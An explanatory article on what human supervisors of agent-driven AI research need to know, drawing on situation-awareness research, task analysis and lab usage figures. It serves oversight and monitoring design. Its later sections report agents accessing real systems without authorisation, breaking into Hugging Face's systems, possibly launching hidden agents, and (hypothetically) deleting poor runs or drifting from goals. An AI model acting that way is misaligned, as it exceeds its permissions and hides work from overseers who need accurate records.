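# Situation awareness requirements for human supervisors of automated AI research

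## What are situation awareness and automated AI research?

Situation awareness is a person's working knowledge of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and where it is going. The idea developed in military aviation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have since applied it to command posts and many other settings in which someone has to keep up with events.

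Automated AI research is research on AI in which AI models do some or all of the work. They write code, launch experiments, read the results and sometimes choose what to try next. A model that uses tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster to carry out a task in many steps is called an agent.

People still have authority over automated AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes staff as setting the research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A supervisor is anyone with the authority to start, redirect, stop or scale up agents' research, whether a researcher with four agents open or an executive approving a large training job. Supervisors' decisions depend on knowing about work they did not do and mostly did not watch.

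### Three levels of awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space" (level 1), comprehending "their meaning" (level 2), and projecting "their status in the near future" (level 3). The human factors engineer Mica Endsley gave this standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a US expert committee, repeats it.

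A pilot is circling near a busy airport on the instructions of air traffic control. She perceives her fuel reading and her place in the landing queue. She comprehends that she can circle for another twenty minutes and still have enough fuel to reach the alternate airport. She projects that the queue will take half an hour to clear, so if she waits for her turn, she will no longer have enough fuel to reach the alternate. She needs all three to see that she should divert now, because the fuel reading alone looks fine.

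For someone supervising AI research, perception is knowing which experiments, agents and changes exist and what state they are in. Comprehension is knowing why the experiments were chosen and what their results show. Projection is knowing what the research is likely to produce if it continues unchanged. What a supervisor needs to know at each level depends on the decisions they make, and human factors researchers have a standard method for identifying these needs called goal-directed task analysis.

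There is decent evidence that situation awareness matters to performance. The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. Many of those studies concern military operations and flying, so applying the result to AI labs is an inference, though a modest one.

Most of pilots' awareness errors were failures of perception, even though it sounds like the easy level. Debra Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, studied incident reports that aviation staff had filed with NASA's confidential safety reporting system. They traced 76% of pilots' awareness errors to perception, about 20% to comprehension and under 4% to projection. In the largest group, roughly a third of all the errors, the information was available but the pilot did not look at it.

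Those shares may understate failures at the higher levels. The reports came from people who had noticed that something went wrong, and a missed altitude is easier to notice afterwards than a poor forecast. A pilot who never saw a warning also had no chance to misunderstand it, so failures at the first level may hide weaknesses at higher levels. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that people know the basic facts just because a screen displays them.

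### Knowledge, and the work of getting it

Endsley uses "situation awareness" to mean the knowledge a person has of a situation, and "situation assessment" to mean the work of acquiring it, such as scanning instruments, reading logs or asking a colleague. A researcher can spend a morning on dashboards and still not know that half the experiments share a bug, while a colleague finds out by asking one good question. Counting the hours people spend on review, or the charts in front of them, therefore measures their effort rather than their situation awareness.

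Situation awareness also differs from the mental models that come with expertise. A mental model is a person's general and fairly stable understanding of how something works, such as how a jet engine responds to the throttle or how a language model's error rate usually falls during training. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what a particular engine or training job is doing now. People use their mental models to build it. A researcher who knows the usual shape of a training curve will spot an odd bump that means nothing to a newcomer, and will have some idea of what comes next.

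A wrong mental model does damage in the same way. Someone who believes that an agent always reports failed attempts will read a report without failures as good news. The National Academies add that people have more to track in teams where work passes back and forth between people and AI. In older systems, people could treat the division of labour as fixed, but when roles shift during the work, they must also keep track of who is doing what.

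### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who only monitor automation tend to lose track of it. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it is clearest when the automation fails and a person has to take over.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had relied on full automation were then slower to make decisions on their own. They still knew the basic data fairly well but had a poorer understanding of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mostly to the shift from active to passive processing, since people understand a problem better when they work through it themselves than when they watch an answer appear.

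In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the overseer's skills decay from lack of use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply that argument to AI labs in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. They also quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The remark is a fair description of being out of the loop, though it is only weak evidence about the company as a whole.

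In a looser arrangement, people are "on the loop". The automation runs too fast, or produces too much, for anyone to check each action, and the National Academies say nobody should expect people in that position to step in before an error happens. They can switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. To do this, they still need to be aware of the pattern of the work, more than of each step.

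### One cycle of automated research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that staff at leading AI companies perform and sorts them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. O\*NET is a database of occupations that economists use to study automation. Suppose a team wants to know whether adding worked proofs to the training data makes a small model better at mathematics.

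Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. An agent might read the team's earlier results and propose ten experiments, ranked by promise. A researcher who picks one usually leaves a record of the choice, such as a message or a ticket. But if the agent picks one partway through a longer task, the choice may appear only in its reasoning log, and the nine rejected ideas may not be recorded at all. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output by volume up to August 2026, but a choice that commits a week of computing can take one line of text.

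In the design phase, the agent turns the idea into a specification of which proofs to use, how many, what to compare against, and which test to apply. The trace is a design document or a settings file. It is valuable to a supervisor because it can show what the team counted as success before it saw any results.

The build phase covers code and datasets. The agent writes the training script, filters the proofs and prepares the test, while version control software records every changed line with its time and author. This record is hard to review because there is so much of it, now that AI writes three quarters or more of the new code at the largest labs. It also shows little about why anyone wanted the change.

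Next the agent launches the experiments. A run is one execution of an experiment, training job or evaluation, and this one question might need a dozen runs. Epoch AI divides the phase into watching runs for problems, keeping the computing hardware healthy, and keeping finished models available to their users. The traces are job records, logs, performance curves and saved copies of the model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude, the company's model, diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer received the question directly but would have had to open the logs to see the earlier steps.

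To analyze the results, the agent compares scores, sets aside runs that crashed and draws charts. It leaves tables, figures and the calculations used to make them. A chart can accurately show eight runs without showing that there were twelve, so a supervisor who wants to know about the other four has to check the job records.

The last step is communication, in which the agent writes up the finding, posts a status update or recommends a next step, and the cycle starts again. A busy supervisor often reads this trace first, and sometimes reads no other. The agent writes it for a reader, whereas job records are a by-product of the work.

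Epoch AI warns that its task list may not stay accurate, because it is based on how human researchers work and future systems might make progress in quite different ways. For example, agents may not need to write memos of key takeaways if they can inform each other some other way. Supervisors would then lose one of the things they can read to stay aware of the research.

### How much agents do now

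The same proposal contains a scale for rating how far AI has taken over a task:

- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text.
- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the calls and joins the pieces.
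- 4, leads: AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs.
- 5, autonomous: AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic applied the scale to itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and none of the measured work had reached "autonomous".

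According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and documents of July 2026. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the level. The Rundown AI notes that the index weights tasks by the human working time they take. Claude therefore rated its own share of the work, on a scale that Epoch AI itself calls quite subjective. The jump from 1% to 26% is probably too large to be noise in the ratings, but the 26% figure is probably not precise to the percentage point.

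The definition of "leads" leaves open how much the human understands, which matters more here than the exact percentage. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise, correct and approve work in the definition's sense without understanding it. The figure therefore shows that a quarter of Anthropic's research is at a level where a human approves the work, but not what that human knows when approving it.

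OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that, for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

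Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is among the jobs agents now do best, which is awkward because researchers have traditionally gained their level 1 awareness by watching runs.

Failures help keep people informed, because someone has to look at the work to intervene. In the six months before its September post, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. As agents finish more tasks without help, supervisors have fewer of these occasions to look at the work and need some other reason to do so.

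### Why this work is hard to follow

A pilot keeps track of one aircraft, but a researcher may have many runs going at once. Most researchers at OpenAI now have four or more agents running at their daily peak, some of them started by other agents. OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. A bug in one run may also invalidate the conclusions of several others, so a supervisor has to know how the runs are connected as well as how each is doing.

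Agents also work through nights and weekends, so a supervisor who understands a project accurately on Friday can return on Monday to find that it has gone through several cycles, each building on choices made in the last. The pace of work across whole companies also seems to be rising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

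OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, 2026 is a small example of how results produced in bulk affect the people checking them. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

An aircraft stays the same throughout a flight, and a pilot's mental model of it can serve for years. AI research, by contrast, produces new AI models, which labs use internally before the public sees them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor. The company calls this recursive self-improvement and says it has not reached that point. Even now, a supervisor's sense of what the agents can do and where they tend to go wrong goes out of date with each new model.

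The supervisor also cannot learn how a new model behaves by reading the code that produced it, because the behaviour emerges from training. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in the research code or data can pass into the trained model, where people may be unable to detect it and can remove it only by retraining the model.

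## How are a supervisor's information needs worked out?

Goal-directed task analysis is a method for finding out what a person needs to know to do a job. An analyst starts with the person's goals, works out which decisions each goal depends on, and lists the information each decision requires. The items on the list that change over time are the person's awareness requirements. Endsley proposed the method in 1993, and analysts have since used it for air traffic controllers, army officers and ship's pilots, among others.

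Starting from the supervisor's decisions suits supervising AI research because a supervisor's job is to control the work as well as follow it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A busy supervisor can do without facts that could never change a decision.

### From goals to information

Jones and Endsley describe the procedure in a chapter of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005). The analyst first reads manuals and job descriptions, partly to learn the vocabulary, and then interviews experts one at a time for up to about two hours each. Jones and Endsley recommend using two interviewers so one can keep asking questions while the other sorts the notes.

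The analyst uses the notes to build a hierarchy with one overall goal at the top, usually three to six main goals under it, and subgoals under those. Keeping an aircraft on course is a goal, whereas reading a chart or programming an autopilot is a task that new equipment could make unnecessary. An analysis built on goals should therefore stay useful when the equipment changes, which matters for a job whose tools change every few months.

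Next, the analyst writes the decisions as questions. A question counts as a decision only if answering it requires combining several pieces of information, which rules out most yes-or-no questions. A question that a single fact would answer belongs further down, among the awareness requirements. For someone supervising agents, "Which of last night's results are sound enough to build on?" is a decision, while "Has run 14 finished?" is an awareness requirement.

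To find the requirements, the analyst asks what the person would need to know for each decision. Experts often answer with raw data. If a pilot mentions altitude, the analyst asks why she needs it and learns that she is checking how far she is from her assigned altitude and from the ground. Other experts answer with a conclusion, such as the strength of the enemy, and the analyst asks which facts it is based on. The analyst then sorts the answers into perception, comprehension and projection.

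Jones and Endsley tell analysts to record what experts would ideally know, even if no existing system can supply it. Otherwise the list would only repeat what today's displays show. Analysts leave out how people get the information, because that varies from person to person and changes with technology.

The experts then check the draft one part at a time, and the analyst revises it after each round. This commonly takes three to ten sessions. A larger group of experts looks for errors and gaps in the final version. An item that one expert never uses stays in if others rely on it. The analyst can also watch people at work and try to match everything they look up to an item in the analysis. If a controller keeps checking something that isn't there, the analysis is probably incomplete.

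### An extract from air traffic control

Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, applied the method to controllers who look after aircraft between airports. They interviewed eight experienced controllers, each in two 90-minute sessions, after replaying one or two real incidents to prompt their memories. They then compared the draft requirements with seven videotaped simulations and sent all of them back to the eight controllers for correction.

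One of the subgoals is to assess the separation between aircraft. Slightly simplified, and with the levels written in, part of its entry runs:

- Question: is the vertical separation within limits?
  - Projection: the vertical distance between the aircraft further along their routes
  - Comprehension: the vertical distance between them now
  - Perception: each aircraft's current altitude, the accuracy of that reading, its assigned altitude, and its rate of climb or descent

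Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 33,000 feet and another, on a crossing route, is at 31,000 feet and climbing at 1,000 feet a minute. The vertical gap between them will close in two minutes. A controller who knows both altitudes but not the rate of climb cannot predict this.

Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, interviewed eight pilots about docking a ship at one difficult wharf in Trois-Rivières, Quebec. They listed 80 requirements for perception, 26 for comprehension and 10 for projection. The pilots used two quite different methods to dock when coming downstream, but their main goals and information needs were similar. This modestly supports the idea that requirements stay the same when techniques change, though the study covered only one manoeuvre.

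### The nearest studies of supervising agents

Nobody appears to have published a goal-directed task analysis of supervising automated AI research. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), empirical research on how people oversee AI systems in real settings is only beginning.

The closest thing to a study of these needs in automated AI research is a set of interviews in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) with 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or almost daily. About half worked in AI or machine learning, and the rest in fields such as neuroscience. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. The interviews are good evidence about where researchers struggle, but *Atlas* uses them to design a workspace for reviewing agents' work, so it does not list the information needed for each decision. It also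 does not set out to cover the people who allocate computing power, halt work or release models.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and asked them to draw their workflows. The resulting map has seven activities: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand and updating reusable instructions. In goal-directed task analysis, most of these count as tasks. Each piece of work had to fit into about 40 minutes, so the study has little bearing on overnight work.

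Supervisors of robot swarms may have more in common with AI researchers than pilots do, because both direct many machines that act partly on their own. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) makes goal-directed task analysis the first step in designing and testing a swarm supervisor's screen. The study covers jobs such as searching for targets, in which the supervisor does not have to judge whether a scientific result is true.

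The roles and requirements below come from applying the method to published accounts of the work. Nobody has validated them with supervisors, so they are closer to a draft for the first round of interviews than to a finished analysis.

### Four supervisor roles

In *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, Endsley recommends analysing each role separately. This shows who needs which information and spares people what only matters for someone else's job. It also makes the analysis easier to rearrange if one person takes on two roles, as may well happen in a small lab.

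| Role | Main decisions | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who launches agents | What should the agents try next? Which runs should stop, continue or grow? Which results are sound enough to build on? | Minutes during a run; an hour or two the morning after |
| Lead who divides computing power among projects | How much should each project get? Which project should give up machines when another needs them? | Days for the regular division; hours when a large job fails or overruns |
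| Safety officer who can halt work | Which work should stop, and how much of it? What has to be true before it restarts? | Minutes to hours for a halt; days for a restart |
| Executive who decides to scale up or release | Which method or model justifies a much larger training job? With what safeguards should a model go to users? | Days to weeks |

Only the researcher's row is based on evidence about actual practice. Suh and colleagues interviewed people whose runs lasted from five minutes to more than 19 hours, and who typically spent from half an hour to over two hours making sense of the output. The times in the other rows are estimates based on how quickly a delay becomes expensive or dangerous, and they will differ between labs.

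Supervisors also need to know more before making a decision that is hard to reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing human decisions at defined points and matching them to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. If a safety officer halts a harmless experiment, the lab loses some computing time and can usually restart from a saved copy. So the officer can reasonably halt work on weak evidence, but should want much better evidence before letting it resume. Releasing a model is harder to undo, especially if users can download it.

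The executive has the most time but is furthest from the work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes researchers who kept their authority while each decision came to depend on a longer chain of agent work than one person could inspect closely. A release decision depends on many such chains. An extra week helps only if the executive, or someone the executive trusts, can use it to find out what happened earlier in those chains.

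### Stop, continue or scale up?

Suppose that one evening a researcher gives a group of agents the earlier question of whether worked proofs in the training data help a small model with mathematics. By nine the next morning the agents have launched 40 runs, of which 22 have finished, 6 have crashed and 12 are still going. The agents report in their summary that the best mixture of proofs and ordinary data beats ordinary data alone by two percentage points. The researcher has to decide whether to stop the experiments, let them continue or scale them up.

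One way to derive the requirements is to ask what would make each option the right one. Stopping is right if the runs are broken, if they have already answered the question, or if the machines would do more good elsewhere. It makes sense to continue if the runs are sound and the remaining ones will probably settle something. Scaling up is worth it if the gain is real and likely to hold in a larger model. None of these conditions appears directly on a dashboard, so the next step is to ask which facts would reveal them:

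- Projection
  - What will the 12 remaining runs add, and when will they finish?
  - What will the agents launch next if nobody steps in?
  - Is the gain likely to survive in a larger model, and what would it cost to find out?
- Comprehension
  - Is the gain bigger than the usual difference between identical runs?
  - Do the runs being compared differ only in the proofs?
  - Why did the agents choose these mixtures, and are they still pursuing the original question?
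  - Do the six crashes have a common cause that might also have affected finished runs?
- Perception
  - Which runs exist, who or what launched each one, and what state is it in?
  - Which data, settings, code and test did each run use?
  - What did each run score, and how much computing has it used?
  - How many mixtures have the agents tried?
  - Who else is waiting for the machines?

When the results look good, a supervisor can easily forget to ask whether the agents are still pursuing the original question. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent can go wrong both in turning a goal into a plan and in turning the plan into action. Agents may also cut corners to make sure a task succeeds. Agents told to look for an improvement from proofs could drift into looking for any improvement at all.

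The number of mixtures matters because the best of many can score well by luck. Suppose 15 of the finished runs each tried a different mixture, the other seven used ordinary data, and the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. Even if proofs made no difference, the best of the 15 mixtures would be expected to beat the average for ordinary data by about 1.7 points. The reported gain of two points is therefore weak evidence, and the researcher should not scale up yet.

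Whether to let the 12 remaining runs finish depends on what they are. If they repeat the best mixture from new random starting points, the researcher should let them finish, because their average will have a standard error of about 0.3 points, small enough to show whether a two-point gain is real. If they are 12 more mixtures, they will make the problem worse, because the best of 27 useless mixtures would lead by about two points through luck alone. In that case it would be better to stop them and run the repeats instead. The summary omits the two simple facts the researcher needs to choose correctly.

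Small details have had large effects in real projects too. One person interviewed by Suh and colleagues discovered by accident that an agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. On a test that a model gets half right, that change would increase the standard error from about one percentage point to about 11. Another traced the failure of a whole experiment to one incorrect if-statement, which they looked for only because their expertise in the field made them suspicious of the result.

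Suh and colleagues also describe an imagined overnight run in which the agent adopts a scoring rule that throws away partly correct answers. Such a rule could produce the entire gain in the proofs example. Models trained on proofs might format their answers in a way the scorer accepts more often, without being any better at mathematics. To rule this out, the researcher would have to know how the test was scored and read some of the rejected answers.

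The list overlaps a good deal with one that other researchers reached by a different method. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that a person approving an agent's actions has to follow its plan, goals, current state and earlier actions while guarding against unintended outcomes, and that current interfaces are unsuited to these demands. Its list has less about whether a result is statistically sound, which matters more in research than in most other uses of agents.

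The researcher has an hour or two for all this. The 12 runs keep using machines in the meantime, so putting off the decision has the same effect as deciding to continue.

### Weaknesses of the method

Goal-directed task analysis depends on people who already know the job. The controllers Endsley and Rodgers interviewed averaged 6.2 years at full performance level, and the ship's pilots averaged 13.9 years of piloting. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of supervising automated research. At Anthropic, Claude led almost none of the research until early 2026, so even people there had only about half a year's practice by August. Bodkin and colleagues add that agents change frequently, so some of that practice is already out of date.

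Interviews also miss needs that people do not know they have. The participant who happened to notice the sample of 20 might not have mentioned sample size if interviewed the day before. In older jobs, experts have had time to discover useful cues. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings were visible. Supervisors of AI research may eventually discover cues as useful as this, but analysts cannot collect them yet.

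In *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, Miller and Feigh discuss how to design for work that does not exist yet, using human spaceflight as their case. They suggest building links from existing work to the imagined kind. For automated research, the obvious starting point is the manager of a human research team, who also has to ask why someone ran an experiment and how many attempts it took. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements* presents another approach, which breaks a system down into goals and the means of reaching them, for control plants with no close existing equivalent. The overnight example relies on similar reasoning, which can show what a decision logically requires but is a poor way to find the practical cues that people pick up on the job.

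Even with good experts, the results depend partly on the analyst. Nasser-Dine (2021), in *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis*, reviewed 87 studies and found no complete and explicit procedure for the method. He points out that Endsley and Rodgers put "projected time in airspace" under comprehension, although it is plainly a projection. Endsley and Rodgers also include a yes-or-no question about vertical separation, a form the later guide discourages. The published extract from the ship study lists an electronic chart display as a requirement, although the display is a source of information, not the information itself.

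Jones and Endsley advise analysts not to worry much about the levels, which they regard as an aid to thinking. Nasser-Dine disagrees because each level calls for a different remedy. A better alert may help someone who failed to perceive something, while someone who failed to project may need a forecast. His objection holds once a lab starts building tools. A lab that mistook "What will the remaining runs add?" for a question of perception might build a counter of unfinished runs, which would not answer it. But while the analyst is still listing the supervisor's needs, omitting one does more harm than assigning it to the wrong level.

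The method also produces long lists without ranking them. For the ship's pilots, it produced 116 requirements for docking at one wharf, more than anyone can attend to at once. But deleting the less urgent ones is risky. Endsley and Rodgers cite a controller who knew that two airliners might come into conflict, became absorbed in secondary tasks and stopped following them. One airliner's pilot avoided a collision with a last-moment manoeuvre that injured 24 people. The list alone is not enough to determine how much a supervisor must know at any moment, or whether several people can divide it between them.

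### Incident reviews and simulated trials

Labs can make up for some of the missing experience by studying their own incidents. Hoffman's guide includes a short interview for this purpose. The interviewer asks someone to describe their most recent problem, builds a timeline with them and lets them correct it. For each step in the timeline, the interviewer then asks what information the person used, where it came from and how they knew whether to trust it. In similar interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), people shared their screens, walked through a real project in which they had run several agents at once, and explained what they watched, what they skimmed and how they could tell that an agent needed attention.

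AI labs have an advantage here because agents leave detailed logs. A reviewer can replay the night, as Endsley and Rodgers replayed incidents for their controllers, and compare what the logs contained with what the supervisor saw. Anything that would have changed the supervisor's decision but never reached them may belong on the list. As with the aviation reports, people only review the problems they notice, so labs should also review a random sample of nights that seemed uneventful.

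Simulated trials can then test the list. Endsley's slides describe the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which the experimenter freezes a simulation at random moments, blanks every display and asks the participant what is going on. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulation's data. A lab could do the same with a recorded set of overnight experiments containing a planted fault, such as a sample of 20 instead of 2,000. During each freeze, it would ask the supervisor how many runs had crashed, which comparisons were fair and what the agents would do next.

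A trial can also show whether supervisors need an item at all. The lab would give the item to half of the supervisors and compare the two groups' decisions. If the group without it did just as well, the item would probably not be a requirement for that decision. Suh and colleagues have already run a trial in which 14 researchers reviewed two long runs, one in the new workspace and one in a standard interface. The participants reported that they understood more with the new workspace, but people can feel well informed and still miss a serious fault. Planting faults in the runs would show whether they had, and incident reviews are a good source of realistic ones.

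## Which experiments are running, and can supervisors tell?

Supervisors can have good logs and still lack perception, the first level of situation awareness. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did things that nobody had approved, and the companies' logs contained the evidence for weeks or months before the people responsible knew.

### What the record needs for each run

A supervisor who can look up ten things about every run can answer most of the perception questions from the overnight example. The entries below describe an imaginary run from that night.

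| Item | Example entry | Why a supervisor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Repeat the best mixture from a new random start | To tell a repeat from a new attempt |
| Person answerable | The researcher who set the agents going | To know whom to wake when something goes wrong |
| Agent and parent agent | Agent 6, which agent 2 launched | To find every run that inherited a mistake from agent 2 |
| Model version | Small model, saved copy of 3 December | To find every run that uses a faulty or unsafe model |
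| Data | Proof collection 4, test set 2 | To check that two runs are comparable |
| Code changes | New scoring rule since the last reviewed version | To see what might explain a jump in scores |
| Computing power | 16 chips since midnight, 5 more hours expected | To decide whether the machines would do more good elsewhere |
| Permissions | Can install software, cannot reach the internet | To judge how much damage the run could do |
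| State | Crashed at 3:12 after two hours | To know whether a score is final |
| Departures from plan | Sample size of 20 instead of 2,000 | To find comparisons that are no longer fair |

If an agent trains or tests a model, the record needs two model versions, one for the agent and one for the model it is working on. The record can state the run's purpose in a single line, but supervisors need more than that to understand why the agent chose that run over others.

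The entries are most useful in combination. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its forthcoming Astra models. OpenAI reported in September that, in the training work it analysed, computing power for Astra fell by 59% in the week after the restriction. Computing power for other models grew by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. A supervisor who saw only the total would have noticed almost nothing, but a breakdown by model version would have shown a large change in what the company was working on.

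Permissions are easy to record incorrectly because people tend to write down what they meant to allow rather than what the system can actually do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A lab could catch this kind of error with a short check at launch that tries to reach an outside address and records the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies keep lists of their AI systems' permissions, and describes this as one of the easiest ways to start tracking oversight.

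The record also has to include runs that failed and runs that an agent abandoned. Crashes can bias the results if, for example, the runs with the longest proofs ran out of memory. Leaving out abandoned runs is worse, since the agent may have dropped them because their scores looked poor.

### Coverage: how many runs are missing?

Coverage is the share of actual runs that appear in the record supervisors see:

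coverage = recorded runs ÷ actual runs

The record cannot show how many experiments were run, because it omits runs that nobody recorded. A lab needs an independent count, such as the bill for computing power, which lists a job whether or not anyone logged its results.

Suppose the record of the overnight experiments shows 40 runs, but the bill lists 50 jobs. If each job is one run, the record covers 80% of the runs. Suppose also that the ten missing runs tested mixtures of proofs and ordinary data, scored badly, and were deleted by an agent. In that case, the agents tried 25 mixtures instead of the 15 the researcher knew about. With the same spread of scores as before, the best of 25 useless mixtures would on average beat ordinary data by about two points through luck alone, which is the entire gain the agents reported.

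A lab should compare computing power as well as the number of runs, because the two can give very different coverage figures. If ten small runs out of fifty went unrecorded and used 1% of the machines' time, coverage would be 99% by computing power and 80% by number. Bills are also incomplete, because one job can contain several experiments and a lab's bill does not list work that its agents do on someone else's computers.

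Anthropic's investigation of its own security tests was initially incomplete. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during the tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which it believed were all the ones in which Claude could have reached the internet. Because of the volume, it relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling files for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

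The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other incident as severe. The second search is much stronger evidence than the first, partly because it did not depend on knowing in advance which tests had internet access. But the original gap was found only because someone had to reassemble the files for an outsider, so a lab that wants to find such gaps should schedule a second count.

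Agents could also create gaps deliberately. METR's May *Frontier Risk Report*, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small set of agents without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large set from an active investigation.

### Information age: how old is the news?

Information age is the time between an event in a run and the moment a supervisor can see it. It must be short enough for supervisors to decide and act before the run can do harm. Suppose a faulty run could overwrite a shared dataset within two hours. If staff need 30 minutes to judge a warning and 10 minutes to stop the run, the warning can be at most 80 minutes old when it reaches them.

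How old a supervisor's information can be depends on what the run can do. Information from the night before may be recent enough for an isolated experiment that can only waste its own share of the machines, but a run that can change shared data needs closer attention. Even a dashboard that refreshes every minute may be showing a status that the agent last updated six hours ago.

Some harmful actions take only seconds, such as sending a message to a stranger or publishing a private file. No display can update fast enough for a supervisor to stop them, so the supervisor has to set permissions before the run starts, or the lab has to block the actions automatically. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic has built that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts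 a person.

### How much can one person read?

Even a complete and current record is of little use if nobody has time to read it. Suppose a researcher keeps eight agents running day and night. In 24 hours they do 192 hours of work, or 24 eight-hour workdays. If each workday contains ten decisions worth checking, the researcher has 240 to check. At three minutes each, reading about them takes 12 hours, during which the agents make another 120 decisions worth checking.

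The ten decisions and three minutes are guesses, but usage figures give some idea of how common the problem is. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As recently as May, the agents had run for less total time than the humans had worked. On the same assumptions, 3.1 agent-workdays would mean 31 decisions and about an hour and a half of reading per person per day, which is a lot but feasible.

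Individual use varies widely around the average. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June, the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which would mean 75 decisions and nearly four hours of reading. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in August at list prices, compared with more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the highest figure was $23,000. Spending is only a rough guide to the amount of work, but it suggests that the people with the most to read have far more than the average.

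Reading every action would take much longer still. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and most of those actions made no progress (Fortune, 2026). At ten seconds each, reading them all would take a person about 49 hours.

If the researcher in the example has one hour a day for reading, she can check 20 of the 240 decisions. The display therefore has to choose about one in twelve, and the order in which it lists them matters a great deal. Many logs put the newest entries at the top, which would bury a serious problem from 3 a.m. under hours of routine updates. A better order would be:

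1. runs that have gone outside their permissions or that no person answers for
2. decisions that are hard to reverse, or that will use a lot of computing power before she next looks
3. faults that could spoil several results at once, such as an error in a shared dataset
4. everything else, as simple counts with a random sample to open.

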